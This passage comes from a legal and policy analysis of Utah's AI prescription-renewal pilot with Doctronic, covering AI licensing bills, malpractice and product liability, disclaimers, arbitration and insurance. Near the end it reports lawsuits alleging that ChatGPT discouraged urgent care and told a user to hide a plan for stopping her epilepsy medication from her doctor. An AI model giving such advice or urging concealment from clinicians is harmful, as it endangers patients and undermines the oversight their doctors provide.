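The rule is in the Act's practice standards, not its conduct code, so clause D may not protect the doctor from it. The doctor's better defense is clause A, which permits the renewals. The Division is unlikely to pursue doctors for joining a program it approved, but a company that copied the service without a waiver would have to take the rule seriously.

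### Bressman's case for licensing AI

In an April 2026 Health Affairs Forefront essay, Bressman compares Utah's approach with American medicine before standardized training. States began licensing doctors in the late nineteenth century because patients faced unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, showed how much their quality varied and led to common standards. States still issue the licenses, but they rely on national bodies to accredit the schools and set the exams.

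AI has no such standards, and Bressman doesn't want companies to set their own. Bressman and colleagues instead propose licensing AI, with tests before it starts work and continuing checks afterwards. They argue that the rules for medical devices suit products with one narrow use, while generative AI performs a range of tasks, as a clinician does. Bressman also wants a central authority to oversee licensing under a single national framework.

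The comparison is strong on standards because Utah's agreement sets no passing score for Phase One, so another state couldn't tell what passing meant. It is weaker on supervision, because nobody approved each bottle a nineteenth-century tonic seller sold. Flexner also had established schools to inspect, whereas there is little comparable evidence about AI prescribers. A closely supervised pilot is one way to collect it. Bressman's criticism of Phase One therefore seems too harsh, but the argument is a good reason not to enter Phase Three before independent experts agree on a test.

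### What a license would mean for software

The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) proposes one version of such a license. It would license the company that operates the AI, not the software itself. A new Board of Autonomous Medical Practice would have the sole power to license and discipline these companies. The bill reserves one of the board's 11 seats for a physician and four for people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI and patient safety.

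A written exam would be a poor entry test because, as Bressman points out, a model can do well on exam questions and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear or respond unpredictably in real use. A better test would include simulated patients who forget to mention a drug or argue when the AI refuses a renewal, and would repeat each case several times.

The Iowa bill leaves the details to the board but requires a fully autonomous AI to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human health care provider" in the same or a similar specialty. However, if the board misses its deadline, usually 90 days, the company can get a temporary license by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements.

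Limits on scope are easier to adapt. The board could limit an AI to certain diseases or counties, cap its number of patients, and require doctors to review a set number of cases first, much as Utah does. No licensed AI could prescribe controlled substances. But a company could treat a consenting patient despite the board's restrictions if a physician attested, for example, that the patient had "multiple chronic conditions". Such patients often take several drugs, which makes renewals riskier.

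Updates are the hardest part of licensing an AI. A doctor's competence changes little in the month after an exam, but a company can change how its software behaves for every patient overnight. A license granted before Doctronic tuned its system to approve more renewals would be weak evidence of the later version's competence.

Iowa's bill deals with updates mainly by requiring the company to save a copy of every version, including its instructions and its weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. The copies would help investigators work out why the AI approved a harmful renewal, but they wouldn't show beforehand that an update was safe. Unless an investigation had begun, the company could delete each copy two years after first using that version, even if it was still using the version to treat patients. A company that rents its model from another developer may not have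 the weights to save.

The bill also requires the AI to stay within the specifications and training data that the company submitted to the board. A large enough change would presumably need new approval, but the bill doesn't make clear how large. A stricter rule could limit the license to one version and make the company rerun a set of hidden test cases before each update. That would delay useful fixes as well as risky changes, so the board would need a faster process for urgent safety fixes.

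To renew its license, a company would send the board a yearly report on its performance and any cases of serious harm. A year is a long time for the board to wait to learn of an injury. By comparison, Doctronic reports to Utah every month.

Revoking an AI's license would be possible but disruptive. Even a suspension could cut off everyone who uses the AI on the same day, not just one doctor's patients. Iowa would require a plan for transferring patients' data, but the patients would still need someone to renew their prescriptions, so a board might hesitate to suspend a popular service. Withdrawing one version of the AI, or stopping it from renewing one group of drugs, would be easier.

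Licensing software could still work despite these problems, but the license would have to be narrower than a doctor's, and regulators would have to test the software far more often than they test doctors.

### What other states have done

Iowa House lawmakers advanced the bill in March. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group opposed it, arguing that existing licensing boards already have rules that evolve with medicine. Idaho legislators introduced a similar bill on March 25, according to BillTrack50's *H0945* (2026). That bill also drew criticism from the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which opposes regulation and marked the bill down for creating a new licensing program.

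Both bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a pro-AI think tank. Both legislatures adjourned for the year, and Manatt Health expected neither bill to advance. The Iowa bill would also have made it easier for companies already approved in another state to get a license, unless that state's patient protections were materially weaker. Without national standards, a company could start in a lenient state and use that approval to expand to others.

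Other states have passed laws that reserve clinical roles for humans, though mostly outside prescribing. Since January 2026, Oregon has prohibited a "nonhuman entity" from using nursing titles, including that of advanced practice registered nurse, according to Quarles. The law protects the title but doesn't directly address whether software may renew a prescription. A company would still have to comply with Oregon's ordinary licensing laws.

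Most of the new restrictions concern therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In Colorado and Maine, therapists may use AI for administrative or supplementary support but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, according to Manatt Health. Vermont bars companies from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. That wording could affect a service like Legion Health's psychiatric renewals if renewing an antidepressant counts as a mental health service.

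Texas regulates the clinician who uses the AI. According to a summary by the American Medical Association, practitioners there must stay within the scope of their license and review all the records they create with AI. A doctor could probably meet that standard in Phase One of a pilot like Utah's, but a named prescriber in Phase Three who never opened the patient's record could not.

Manatt Health's survey, which covers roughly the first half of 2026, describes no new state law that either generally authorizes AI to prescribe or forbids it across all of medicine. In most states, a company that wanted to offer autonomous renewals would therefore face licensing laws that, like Utah's, don't mention software.

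## Who can be sued for malpractice

The licensing rules let the state punish someone for a bad renewal, but a patient who wants compensation for a hospital bill has to sue, usually for malpractice. The agreement leaves that right in place. The possible defendants are the doctor who reviewed the renewal, the doctor whose name is on it, the doctor who first prescribed the drug, Doctronic and the state. The patient's chances against most of them depend on which phase the pilot is in.

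### A renewal that looks routine

A hypothetical woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, weighs 58 kg and takes 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day. That is the usual dose under the drug's US label, but the label halves it for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

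At 79 she met only the weight criterion, so the 5 mg dose her cardiologist prescribed was correct. She turns 80, runs out of refills and asks Doctronic for a renewal. Apixaban is on the formulary, but the AI may not change a dose, so it should escalate her case to a doctor. Suppose it instead renews the 5 mg tablets for 90 days, and six weeks later she is hospitalized with serious stomach bleeding.

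Software could miss this because nothing about the prescription has changed, so her pill bottle, her pharmacy record and her own account all match. The identity check would probably reveal her age, but the eight-part interview in the agreement doesn't mention weight, and it covers whether she has had her blood tests, not what they showed. Doctronic may well ask apixaban patients more than the agreement requires.

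### What she has to prove

She has to show that four things are more likely true than not:

- the defendant owed her a duty of care, which normally comes from a relationship between provider and patient;
- the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care;
- the breach caused the bleeding;
- the bleeding did her real damage, which a hospital stay easily proves.

The Utah Health Care Malpractice Act adds its own rules, which appear in the Utah State Legislature's *Civil Actions* (2025). They seem to be current, because none of the summaries of the year's health bills in the Legislature's *2026 Passed Legislation* (2026) mentions a change to the Act.

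The Act covers claims against a "health care provider". Its definition lists hospitals, physicians, pharmacists and many others, then adds "others rendering similar care and services". The definition also includes a corporation that "causes to be rendered" health care as a physician. The doctors clearly qualify. Doctronic probably does too, since its service is getting prescriptions to patients. In *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, Doctronic tells patients that the AI sends a prescription "the same way any provider would". The best counterargument is that a software company doesn't resemble the others on the list, nearly all of whom need a state license.

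Doctronic may want to be classed as a provider, because the Act gives providers a cap on damages, a two-year deadline for claims and a screening panel. The patient may do better by suing it as a technology company. She couldn't avoid the Act by relabeling her claim, because the Act covers any claim for injury from a provider's health care, "whether in contract, tort, breach of warranty, wrongful death, or otherwise". She would have to show that Doctronic isn't a provider, or that her injury came from something other than health care, such as a defective product.

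### Before she can go to court

Before suing, the patient must give each defendant 90 days' notice. Within 60 days of that notice, she must request a review panel made up of a lawyer, at least one provider in the defendant's specialty and a member of the public. The panel meets in private and gives an opinion on whether each claim has merit. Nobody can use the opinion as evidence in court, and it doesn't stop her from suing. The parties can agree to skip the panel.

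The Division appoints the panel, but it also agreed not to enforce its own rules against Doctronic. The panelists must swear that they have no conflict of interest, but the Division doesn't have to. This is more awkward than unfair, because the Division doesn't decide the claim.

The panel rules are also written for defendants who are people or medical facilities. A patient who loses before the panel and then in court may have to pay the defendant's legal fees, unless she has filed an affidavit of merit, which includes a sworn opinion from another provider that the claim is reasonable. If she sues a doctor, any fully licensed physician can give that opinion. If no defendant is a physician, it must come from someone with the same specialty or class of license as the defendants, and Doctronic has neither. Read literally, the rule might leave a patient who sues only Doctronic with nobody qualified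 to give the opinion, which is a practical reason to sue a doctor as well.

The process is slow. Suppose Doctronic renewed her prescription on June 1, 2026, and she bled on July 15, learned in the hospital that her dose was too high and sent her notice on September 1. If everyone used all the time allowed, her case would go like this:

| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| She requests a panel | 60 days from the notice | October 31, 2026 |
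| The panel finishes its review | 180 days from the request | April 29, 2027 |
| The panel gives its opinion | 30 days from the end of the review | May 29, 2027 |
| Her time to sue runs out | Two years from discovering the injury, not counting time the panel process adds | July 15, 2028 |

A patient who discovers an injury late has at most four years from the renewal, apart from exceptions such as a provider's fraudulent concealment.

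### What she could recover

The Act limits damages for pain, suffering and inconvenience to $450,000. The Utah Judiciary's *Cap on Damages* lists no adjustment after May 2010, and Counsel Stack's *Limitation of award of noneconomic damages and economic damages in malpractice actions* (2026) still gives the $450,000 figure. Van Wey Law's *Statute of Limitations* is out of date in describing the cap as rising with inflation.

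The cap limits older patients' claims more than younger patients'. A 40-year-old who can never work again can claim decades of lost earnings, which the Act doesn't cap. A retired woman of 80 has no earnings to lose, so a larger share of her claim is subject to the cap. She can recover medical costs, but for past treatment she gets only what she or her insurer paid or what she still owes, which may be much less than the hospital billed.

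The cap on damages doesn't apply when a patient dies and her family sues for wrongful death. Van Wey Law cites a 2015 Utah Supreme Court decision, *Smith v. United States*, for this rule. The cap doesn't apply to punitive damages either.

Utah also limits a malpractice lawyer's contingency fee to a third of the patient's compensation. Medical experts are expensive, so a patient who recovers quickly from a bleed, and whose damages would probably be small, may have trouble finding a lawyer to take the case.

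### The doctors

In Phase One, the patient's strongest claim is against the doctor who reviewed the renewal. That doctor made the final decision, and a careful doctor renewing apixaban for an 80-year-old would check her weight and kidney function. If the AI's notes left out her weight, the doctor should have asked for it. The doctor could argue that the AI had presented the case as routine, but the review exists to catch this kind of mistake.

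In Phase Two, the doctor sees the renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review. If the doctor reviews it two days later and misses the problem, the patient's claim is almost as strong as in Phase One, because a phone call could have corrected the dose weeks before she bled. If the doctor doesn't review it for two months, even a perfect review would come too late to help her. Her complaint would then be about the delay, and Doctronic would probably be responsible for that.

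In Phase Three, there is probably no reviewing doctor to sue. The named prescriber then becomes the main human defendant.

The best argument for the doctor named on the prescription is that they owed the woman no duty. The Act defines a patient as someone under a provider's care "under a contract, express or implied", and the doctor never met her or saw her request. She would reply that the doctor agreed to put their name on her prescription and that the pharmacy relied on it.

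The patient's argument seems stronger. A doctor who lends their name to apixaban renewals can foresee that some patients will need a different dose, and could ask before agreeing whether the software checks age, weight and kidney function. The patient could argue that lending the name without asking was careless, even though the doctor knew nothing about her.

Clause D doesn't block lawsuits, but a rule Utah added in 2025 gives the named prescriber some protection. If a provider has at least $1 million of insurance, a malpractice plaintiff generally can't collect from the provider's personal income or assets unless the conduct was willful and malicious or intentionally fraudulent. An insured doctor therefore probably wouldn't lose their house over a renewal they never saw, but a doctor without that coverage could. Anyone joining the pilot has good reason to check that their policy covers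 these renewals.

Her cardiologist has the best defense of the three doctors. The dose was correct when the cardiologist prescribed it, and that authorization has since run out. The signed agreement doesn't require Doctronic to tell a patient's regular doctor about a renewal, so the cardiologist may not know about it. The claim against the cardiologist would be stronger if she had turned 80 while the cardiologist's own refills were still running.

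The malpractice claim would also be stronger if she saw the cardiologist after the renewal but before the bleed. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the standard of care may come to include asking patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. The patient wouldn't need that new duty here because, as Etkin and Joralemon point out, clinicians already have to ask about everything a patient takes. That question should have revealed the 5 mg tablets.

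### Doctronic

The patient could sue Doctronic in every phase. If one of its employees carelessly approved her renewal in Phase One, the company would normally be vicariously liable.

Holding Doctronic liable for a doctor's malpractice is harder if the doctor was an independent contractor, and the agreement allows for both employees and contractors. The patient could argue that she reasonably believed the doctor worked for Doctronic. Utah limits this argument when the outside doctor has insurance and "privileges" with the provider. Privileges usually mean permission to treat patients at a hospital, so the limit may not apply to a telehealth company.

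Vicarious liability makes a company responsible for the wrongs of people who act for it, so it doesn't fit errors made by the AI itself. If no human reviewed the renewal, the patient would do better to argue that Doctronic was careless in how it ran the service.

One version of that claim is negligent supervision. She could argue that Doctronic gave its reviewers too many cases or too little information about each one. She couldn't sue it for failing to check the reviewers' qualifications, because Utah doesn't allow claims for negligent credentialing in malpractice suits.

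A better claim, especially in Phase Three, is that Doctronic designed the service carelessly. The company chose to offer apixaban, and it decides what the AI asks and when the AI escalates a case. If the AI never asks about weight, it could make the same mistake with every light patient who turns 80, which is worse than one doctor's lapse and easier to foresee.

The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. A patient suing for malpractice probably couldn't enforce that promise herself, but she could use it as evidence of the responsibilities Doctronic had accepted.

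Doctronic also promised to log every decision the AI makes, which should show whether it asked about her weight. Getting the log may take a lawsuit, because the agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that gives patients access to their records. The Division can subpoena medical records for the review panel, but Doctronic might argue that a software log isn't a medical record.

### The state

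A claim by the patient against the Office and the Division for letting an AI renew a blood thinner at all would almost certainly fail. Utah's Governmental Immunity Act protects the state from negligence claims over its decisions to grant licenses, approvals and similar permissions. The law authorizing the pilot adds further protection, and the agreement doesn't waive the state's immunity.

Doctronic would have to cover the cost of any claim that did succeed, so the patient would be better off suing the company directly.

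### Which standard applies to software

To show a breach, the plaintiff needs a standard for judging the AI. According to Etkin and Joralemon, the usual test is what a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and circumstances would have done. They leave Utah's pilot out of their analysis because it raises separate questions about licensing and the corporate practice of medicine.

A court would probably start with the same test for Doctronic's AI. In its proposal, the company describes the AI as doing a job "currently performed by physicians" and promises that its renewals will "meet or exceed traditional clinical standards". Fortune (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its malpractice policy holds the AI to the same legal standard, presumably a doctor's. The policy doesn't determine which standard a court applies, but it would be awkward for Doctronic to argue for a lower one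 after making that claim.

Doctronic could accept being held to a doctor's standard and argue that doctors aren't very thorough about renewals. Its proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and the Office's memorandum describes ordinary practice in similar terms. If many doctors would have renewed the patient's apixaban without checking her weight, the AI may have done no worse than they do.

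Common practice is a weak defense for apixaban. It is evidence of what is reasonable, but a common shortcut can still be careless, and the drug's label lists the dose criteria. The memorandum also proposed extra safeguards for blood thinners, which suggests that the Office didn't think ordinary practice was careful enough for these drugs.

A court could also set a higher standard for software than for doctors, because a program can check a dosing rule every time, while a tired doctor may forget it. The choice of standard hardly matters in this case, since either would require someone to notice the patient's age and weight. It would matter more for a drug interaction that few doctors know about but good software would catch. There are still too few similar systems to say what good software should catch.

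The standard of care for doctors may also rise. Etkin and Joralemon cite earlier legal work suggesting that, as AI tools improve, a doctor could commit malpractice by not using them. If software reliably caught patients who had turned 80 and were on the wrong dose, a clinic that ignored it might have trouble defending its failure to catch one.

If the patient sues over the design of the service, the court compares Doctronic's conduct with that of a careful company, not a careful doctor. The evidence would include whether Doctronic tested the AI on patients who had recently crossed a dosing threshold, and what it did when its reviewers found mistakes.

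### Whether following the protocol is a defense

Doctronic would probably argue that it followed the safety protocol in the agreement. Following a regulator's rules is usually good evidence of care, but it isn't conclusive, because such rules often set only a minimum standard.

Doctronic may not have followed the protocol in this case. The AI has to escalate cases that "fall outside established guidelines", and this patient was getting twice the dose the label recommends for her. Doctronic could reply that its programmed rules didn't flag her case, but the patient would then ask why those rules left out part of the label.

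The defense would be much stronger if the AI had asked her weight and she had answered 65 kg. On that answer, and assuming normal kidney function, she would have met only one of the criteria, and 5 mg would have been the right dose. A careful doctor working remotely might have made the same decision. She could still argue that Doctronic should have checked her medical records.

### Why causation is hard to prove

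Even if everyone agrees that the dose was wrong, the plaintiff still has to prove that it caused the bleed. Apixaban can cause serious bleeding at the correct dose, and an 80-year-old who doesn't take it can still bleed from a stomach ulcer.

Suppose that of 1,000 patients like her, 40 would have a serious bleed within a year on 5 mg, and 28 would have one on 2.5 mg. (These numbers are invented.) The higher dose would account for 12 of the 40 bleeds, or 30%. She needs to show more than 50%, so on these figures alone she would lose, even though the AI clearly made a mistake. Statistics alone would be enough only if the higher dose more than doubled the risk.

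Evidence about the patient's own case could decide whether her claim succeeds. A blood test at the hospital might show an unusually high level of apixaban. Doctors might also rule out an ulcer, or find that her kidneys had been clearing the drug slowly. If she had been taking ibuprofen, Doctronic would blame that, and she would ask whether the AI had warned her about it.

She also has to show that escalating her case would have made a difference. This should be easier, because the label is clear and a careful doctor would probably have halved the dose. Doctronic might argue that some doctors keep patients on the full dose because they worry more about strokes. In Phase One, its own doctor saw the case and approved 5 mg, which would support this argument but be awkward for Doctronic to cite.

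Under section 78B-5-818 of the Utah Code, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, and the patient's fault reduces what she recovers. If her losses were $400,000 and a jury put 60% of the fault on Doctronic, 15% on the named prescriber and 25% on her for not mentioning that she took ibuprofen, Doctronic would owe $240,000 and the prescriber $60,000. If Doctronic couldn't pay, she couldn't collect its share from the prescriber. The defendants might also blame the pharmacist who dispensed the tablets.

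### Why no court has answered these questions

Michelle Mello noted in June 2026 remarks quoted by Stanford Law School that courts have rarely been asked who is liable. She also saw little sign that many such claims were coming.

Since then, people have sued over medical advice from AI, but the known cases involve OpenAI's ChatGPT. In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. He also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading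 to mental health crisis* describes another case, in which the plaintiff says ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment.

A third case is closer to prescribing. The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle are suing OpenAI over her death, according to *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet (גואטה, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for stopping her epilepsy drug, and told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI said its newer versions are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent attention.

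These cases could help settle whether an AI company owes a duty to someone who follows its software's medical advice. They will do little to clarify a named prescriber's liability, because ChatGPT didn't issue a prescription under a doctor's name.

No lawsuit against Doctronic over a renewal is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that the pilot has hurt nobody. Doctors were still approving every renewal in July, and Utah's review process is confidential and can take most of a year, so an injured patient could have started a claim without the public knowing. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell the Office about any harm to users and any legal action within 30 days of the agreement's end. If the agreement expired in October, that report was due in late November.

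## Product liability, disclaimers and insurance

An injured patient could also sue Doctronic by claiming that its software is a defective product. Malpractice and negligence claims require proof that someone was careless, but product liability is generally strict, so a company can be liable for selling a dangerously defective product even if it took care. If a court accepted that the injury came from a product and not from health care, the patient might also avoid the Malpractice Act's screening panel and damages cap.

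### What the patient would have to show

A design defect is a flaw in the plan for a product, so every copy has it. A renewal system might have one if it never collects a patient's weight, even when the right dose depends on it. Failure to warn means a company didn't tell people about a danger it knew or should have known about. For example, Doctronic might not tell patients that its AI doesn't have their blood test results.

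Under Utah's Product Liability Act (Utah Code sections 78B-6-701 to 78B-6-707), a claim requires a defect that made the product "unreasonably dangerous" and that existed when the manufacturer or first seller sold it. A product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary, prudent user would expect, taking into account what the particular user knew. A retired pharmacist who knew a drug's dosing rule might therefore have a weaker claim than someone who did not know the rule.

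The timing rule fits physical products, such as ladders, better than software. Doctronic can change its AI overnight, so the patient would have to show how the system worked on the day it handled the request. The company's decision log should help with that.

Federal courts applying Utah law have also looked for a safer design that was practical at the time. Doctronic's video visits could be evidence of one. Under its *Terms of Service*, a patient who books a visit authorizes the doctor to retrieve medical records through health information networks. Doctronic would struggle to argue that it couldn't do the same for blood thinner renewals. Its best answer is that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in May whether to require access to patients' records and argued against requiring it.

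The Act also presumes that a product isn't defective if its design met government standards for the industry. Doctronic might cite the safety protocol in the agreement, but the company wrote that protocol, and it applies only to Doctronic. The presumption is also rebuttable, so the patient could still win with good enough evidence.

### Whether AI software is a product

All of this assumes that the software is a product, a word the Act doesn't define. Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and treated services and information differently.

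In May 2025, a federal district court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that an AI chatbot can be a product in a design defect claim. According to Etkin and Joralemon, the claim survived the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The court found that only flaws in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed, could support a product claim. That distinction would help a Doctronic patient, because a missing question about weight is a flaw in how the system works.

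*Garcia* is a weak precedent. The court let the case proceed without finding the chatbot defective, and its ruling doesn't bind Utah's courts. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. Similar claims against OpenAI began with a wrongful death complaint filed in San Francisco in August 2025, but a complaint contains only allegations.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The article names no decision that supports this. In the one medical case it describes, an Alabama wrongful death suit over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

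Doctronic seems to have prepared a similar argument. Its current terms describe each Utah renewal as "the practice of medicine by that physician", meaning the named prescriber, "whether or not that physician reviews" it. If a renewal is a doctor's medical act, it looks less like a product and less like Doctronic's responsibility. The argument is persuasive in Phase One, when a doctor makes the decision. In Phase Three the software would make most decisions, and a court would probably give that more weight than the contract's description.

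The same passage tells patients that they have a physician-patient relationship with the named prescriber. This undercuts the prescriber's best defense to a malpractice claim, which is that the prescriber owed the patient no duty.

### The learned intermediary rule

Drug makers usually warn doctors rather than patients about a drug's risks, and under the learned intermediary rule, that is enough to meet their duty to warn. Courts reason that the prescribing clinician knows the patient and can decide which risks matter. The clinician then has to pass the warning on, and a patient who never hears it may have a malpractice claim against the clinician.

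Etkin and Joralemon argue that, as a result, an AI developer's liability depends on whether a clinician stands between the developer and the patient. If the AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging a drug interaction in a hospital's records system, the rule may still protect the developer. If the AI advises the patient directly, the reason for that protection disappears and the developer owes its duty to the patient. It is unsettled whether the patient's claim would then be for strict product liability, negligence or something else.

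They treat Utah's pilot as a separate, narrower pathway and don't put it on either map. Their reasoning still gives a fairly clear answer for each phase:

| Phase | When a doctor sees the renewal | Closest map | Whom Doctronic must warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Before it goes to the pharmacy | AI behind a clinician | Probably the reviewing doctor |
| Two | After it goes to the pharmacy | AI direct to the patient, at least until the review | Probably the patient |
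| Three | Afterwards, for a sample of 5–10% | AI direct to the patient | Probably the patient |

A request that the AI escalates belongs on the clinician map in every phase, because a doctor decides it.

Even in Phase One, the rule fits imperfectly. It assumes a doctor with independent knowledge of the patient, but the reviewer may know little beyond what the AI collected. Some scholars also doubt that doctors can effectively check a system whose reasoning they can't see. At a minimum, Doctronic would have to tell its reviewers what the AI tends to miss.

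In Phase Three, Doctronic could argue that the named prescriber is the intermediary, because that doctor sets the protocol the AI follows. This argument is weak because a doctor is trusted with the warning for knowing the particular patient, and a protocol contains no such knowledge.

The rule covers only warnings, so a patient could bring a design defect claim in any phase. If Doctronic has to warn patients directly, its terms may not warn them adequately. The terms list the risks of video visits, including that the doctor may have incomplete information. The part on Utah renewals has no such list, although the chatbot may give its own warnings.

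### What the terms of service limit

Doctronic's *Terms of Service* (2024), which predate the pilot, described the chatbot as "frequently incorrect" and limited the company's liability to as little as $1. They also purported to exclude damages for bodily injury under any legal theory, including product liability.

Doctronic's current *Terms of Service* exempt Utah renewals from the disclaimers that apply to its free chatbot, as did a version from June. In March 2026, Mello had warned that the company's terms disclaimed liability for harm caused by its products, according to Stanford Health Policy, but this no longer describes the terms for renewals. A user of the free chatbot can generally recover no more than $200. For Utah renewals, the company's liability "shall not exceed the limits of the applicable professional and technology liability insurance".

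The state may have asked for this change when it sought clearer terms on liability. It's a large improvement for patients, though those who agreed to an earlier version might still face a dispute over which terms apply.

The terms still exclude "consequential" and punitive damages for every service, including renewals, and lawyers could dispute whether a hospital bill counts as consequential. Patients also agree to a liability cap without knowing the amount, because Doctronic doesn't publish its insurance limits.

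The cap could matter most if one flaw harmed many people. Suppose the insurance paid up to $3 million in total (an invented figure) and ten patients each lost $400,000, for a total of $4 million. If the cap applies to all renewal claims together, which the wording allows, $1 million would go unpaid even if Doctronic had the money.

Patients also don't have to cover Doctronic's costs when a renewal goes wrong, unless they knowingly gave false or seriously incomplete information or materially breached the terms. A patient who hid their ibuprofen use to get the renewal might therefore have to pay, but one who forgot to mention it should not.

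### Whether those limits would hold in Utah

Utah courts often enforce waivers that people sign before risky recreation. In *Berry v. Greater Park City* (2007), the Utah Supreme Court enforced one against a skier but recognized an exception for services that affect the public interest. It drew on *Tunkl v. Regents* to define that exception. In that 1963 case, a hospital had made a patient sign away the right to sue for negligence, and the California court refused to enforce the release. A complete disclaimer for prescription renewals would probably fail in Utah for the same reasons: people need medical care and can't bargain over the terms.

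A cap at the insurance limits is easier to defend, because it leaves the patient a substantial claim. A court would probably consider how high the limits are. If other claims had used up the policy, the cap would work much like a complete disclaimer. Doctronic's terms also make an exception for any liability that the law doesn't allow the company to limit.

The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't settle whether Doctronic can limit patients' remedies in its terms of service. Its promise to preserve those remedies covers only the effects of the agreement itself. The terms of service are a separate contract between Doctronic and the patient, so limits there don't directly breach that promise. The patient's better argument is that Utah allowed the pilot on the understanding that remedies would survive, and that enforcing a private waiver would defeat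 that policy. The Office could remove the doubt by ordering Doctronic to drop the limits.

### Arbitration

Doctronic's terms send most disputes to binding arbitration, in which one arbitrator from JAMS, a private dispute resolution company, decides the case instead of a judge and jury. Before arbitration, the patient must spend at least 30 days trying to settle. Patients can't take part in a class action, but they can still use small claims court.

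A patient can opt out by sending written notice to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of first registering or agreeing to the terms. Few people will do this before anything has gone wrong. The AI can authorize a 90-day supply, so the pills could injure a patient after the deadline.

Utah allows arbitration of malpractice claims but regulates the agreements. Under section 78B-3-421 of the Utah Code, a provider must explain the arbitration terms in writing and give the patient ten days to back out. A provider generally can't refuse care because a patient won't agree. Three arbitrators hear the claim unless both sides agree to use one. Doctronic gives patients 30 days to back out, longer than the statute requires, but they must accept the terms before they can use the renewal service, and the terms don't offer the three-person panel.

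A patient could cite those gaps to try to get into court. Doctronic would reply that its terms invoke the Federal Arbitration Act, which generally overrides state rules that impose special requirements on arbitration agreements. It might also argue that Utah's rules don't apply because it isn't a health care provider. The terms also let the arbitrator decide whether a claim belongs in arbitration. Courts seem more likely to enforce the arbitration clause than a broad disclaimer.

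The arbitration agreement is between the patient and Doctronic, Inc., but the doctors work through affiliated medical practices that the terms call DPG. The patient might therefore have to arbitrate against the company while suing the named prescriber in court. Because Utah divides damages by fault, each defendant would have reason to blame the other, who would not be part of the same proceeding.

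### The malpractice policy

According to Stanford Law School, Doctronic describes the malpractice policy covering its AI as the first of its kind. The current terms refer to "professional" and "technology" insurance held by Doctronic or DPG, which suggests more than one kind of coverage.

The policy's insurer, limits and exclusions aren't public. It's also unclear whether the policy covers a named prescriber who didn't review the renewal, or whether it would pay if Doctronic had broken the agreement. Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If Doctronic's is one of them, the company would need to keep its cover or buy an extension after the pilot ended, because a patient may have two years or more to sue.

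Insurance pays for liability but doesn't determine who is liable. If a court found that Doctronic owed the patient nothing, the policy might pay the company's lawyers but would pay the patient nothing. If the court found Doctronic liable but a policy exclusion applied, the company would pay from its own funds. Doctronic's terms blur the distinction between liability and coverage by using the insurance limits to cap what the company owes. If the insurer refused to cover a claim, Doctronic might argue that no insurance was "applicable" and that the cap was therefore zero, though a court would be unlikely to accept that.

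A malpractice policy may also not cover a claim that the software is a defective product. The insurer Beazley found that one injury involving AI can lead to claims under malpractice, technology, cyber and general liability policies at once (Rosanes, 2026, *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it*). Beazley surveyed 600 executives and reported that 53% of digital health firms now buy a single policy covering several risks, up from 40% in 2024. Beazley sells this kind of insurance, so it benefits when firms worry about gaps in their coverage. Its claims records from the past decade are more useful evidence, and they show that medical negligence was the most frequent and most expensive cause of loss, followed by improper supervision. A patient would probably allege improper supervision in the pilot's later phases.

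### How other insurers treat AI

Some malpractice insurers were adding special AI coverage before the pilot began, particularly for practices that rely heavily on AI, according to Deepika Srivastava in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025). Srivastava is chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer. The company's *How Is AI Changing Malpractice Insurance and Risk?* (2026) says it continues to defend physicians as they adopt new technology. That is reassuring for a doctor who uses AI as a tool, but it isn't a promise to cover renewals that no doctor reviewed.

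Medical Protection, a British organization that defends doctors, helps members with claims involving AI only if the system isn't fully autonomous and a human remains the decision maker. A doctor in Phase One would meet those conditions, but a named prescriber in Phase Three probably wouldn't, because the AI would have made the decision.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It wants AI manufacturers and vendors to be responsible, and sometimes health systems that require doctors to use a product, as Bettelheim reports. Under such a law, patients would seek compensation mainly through claims against the company, which is why the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. It wants them to disclose their products' limitations and performance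 data too, which a patient claiming failure to warn could use to show what the company knew.

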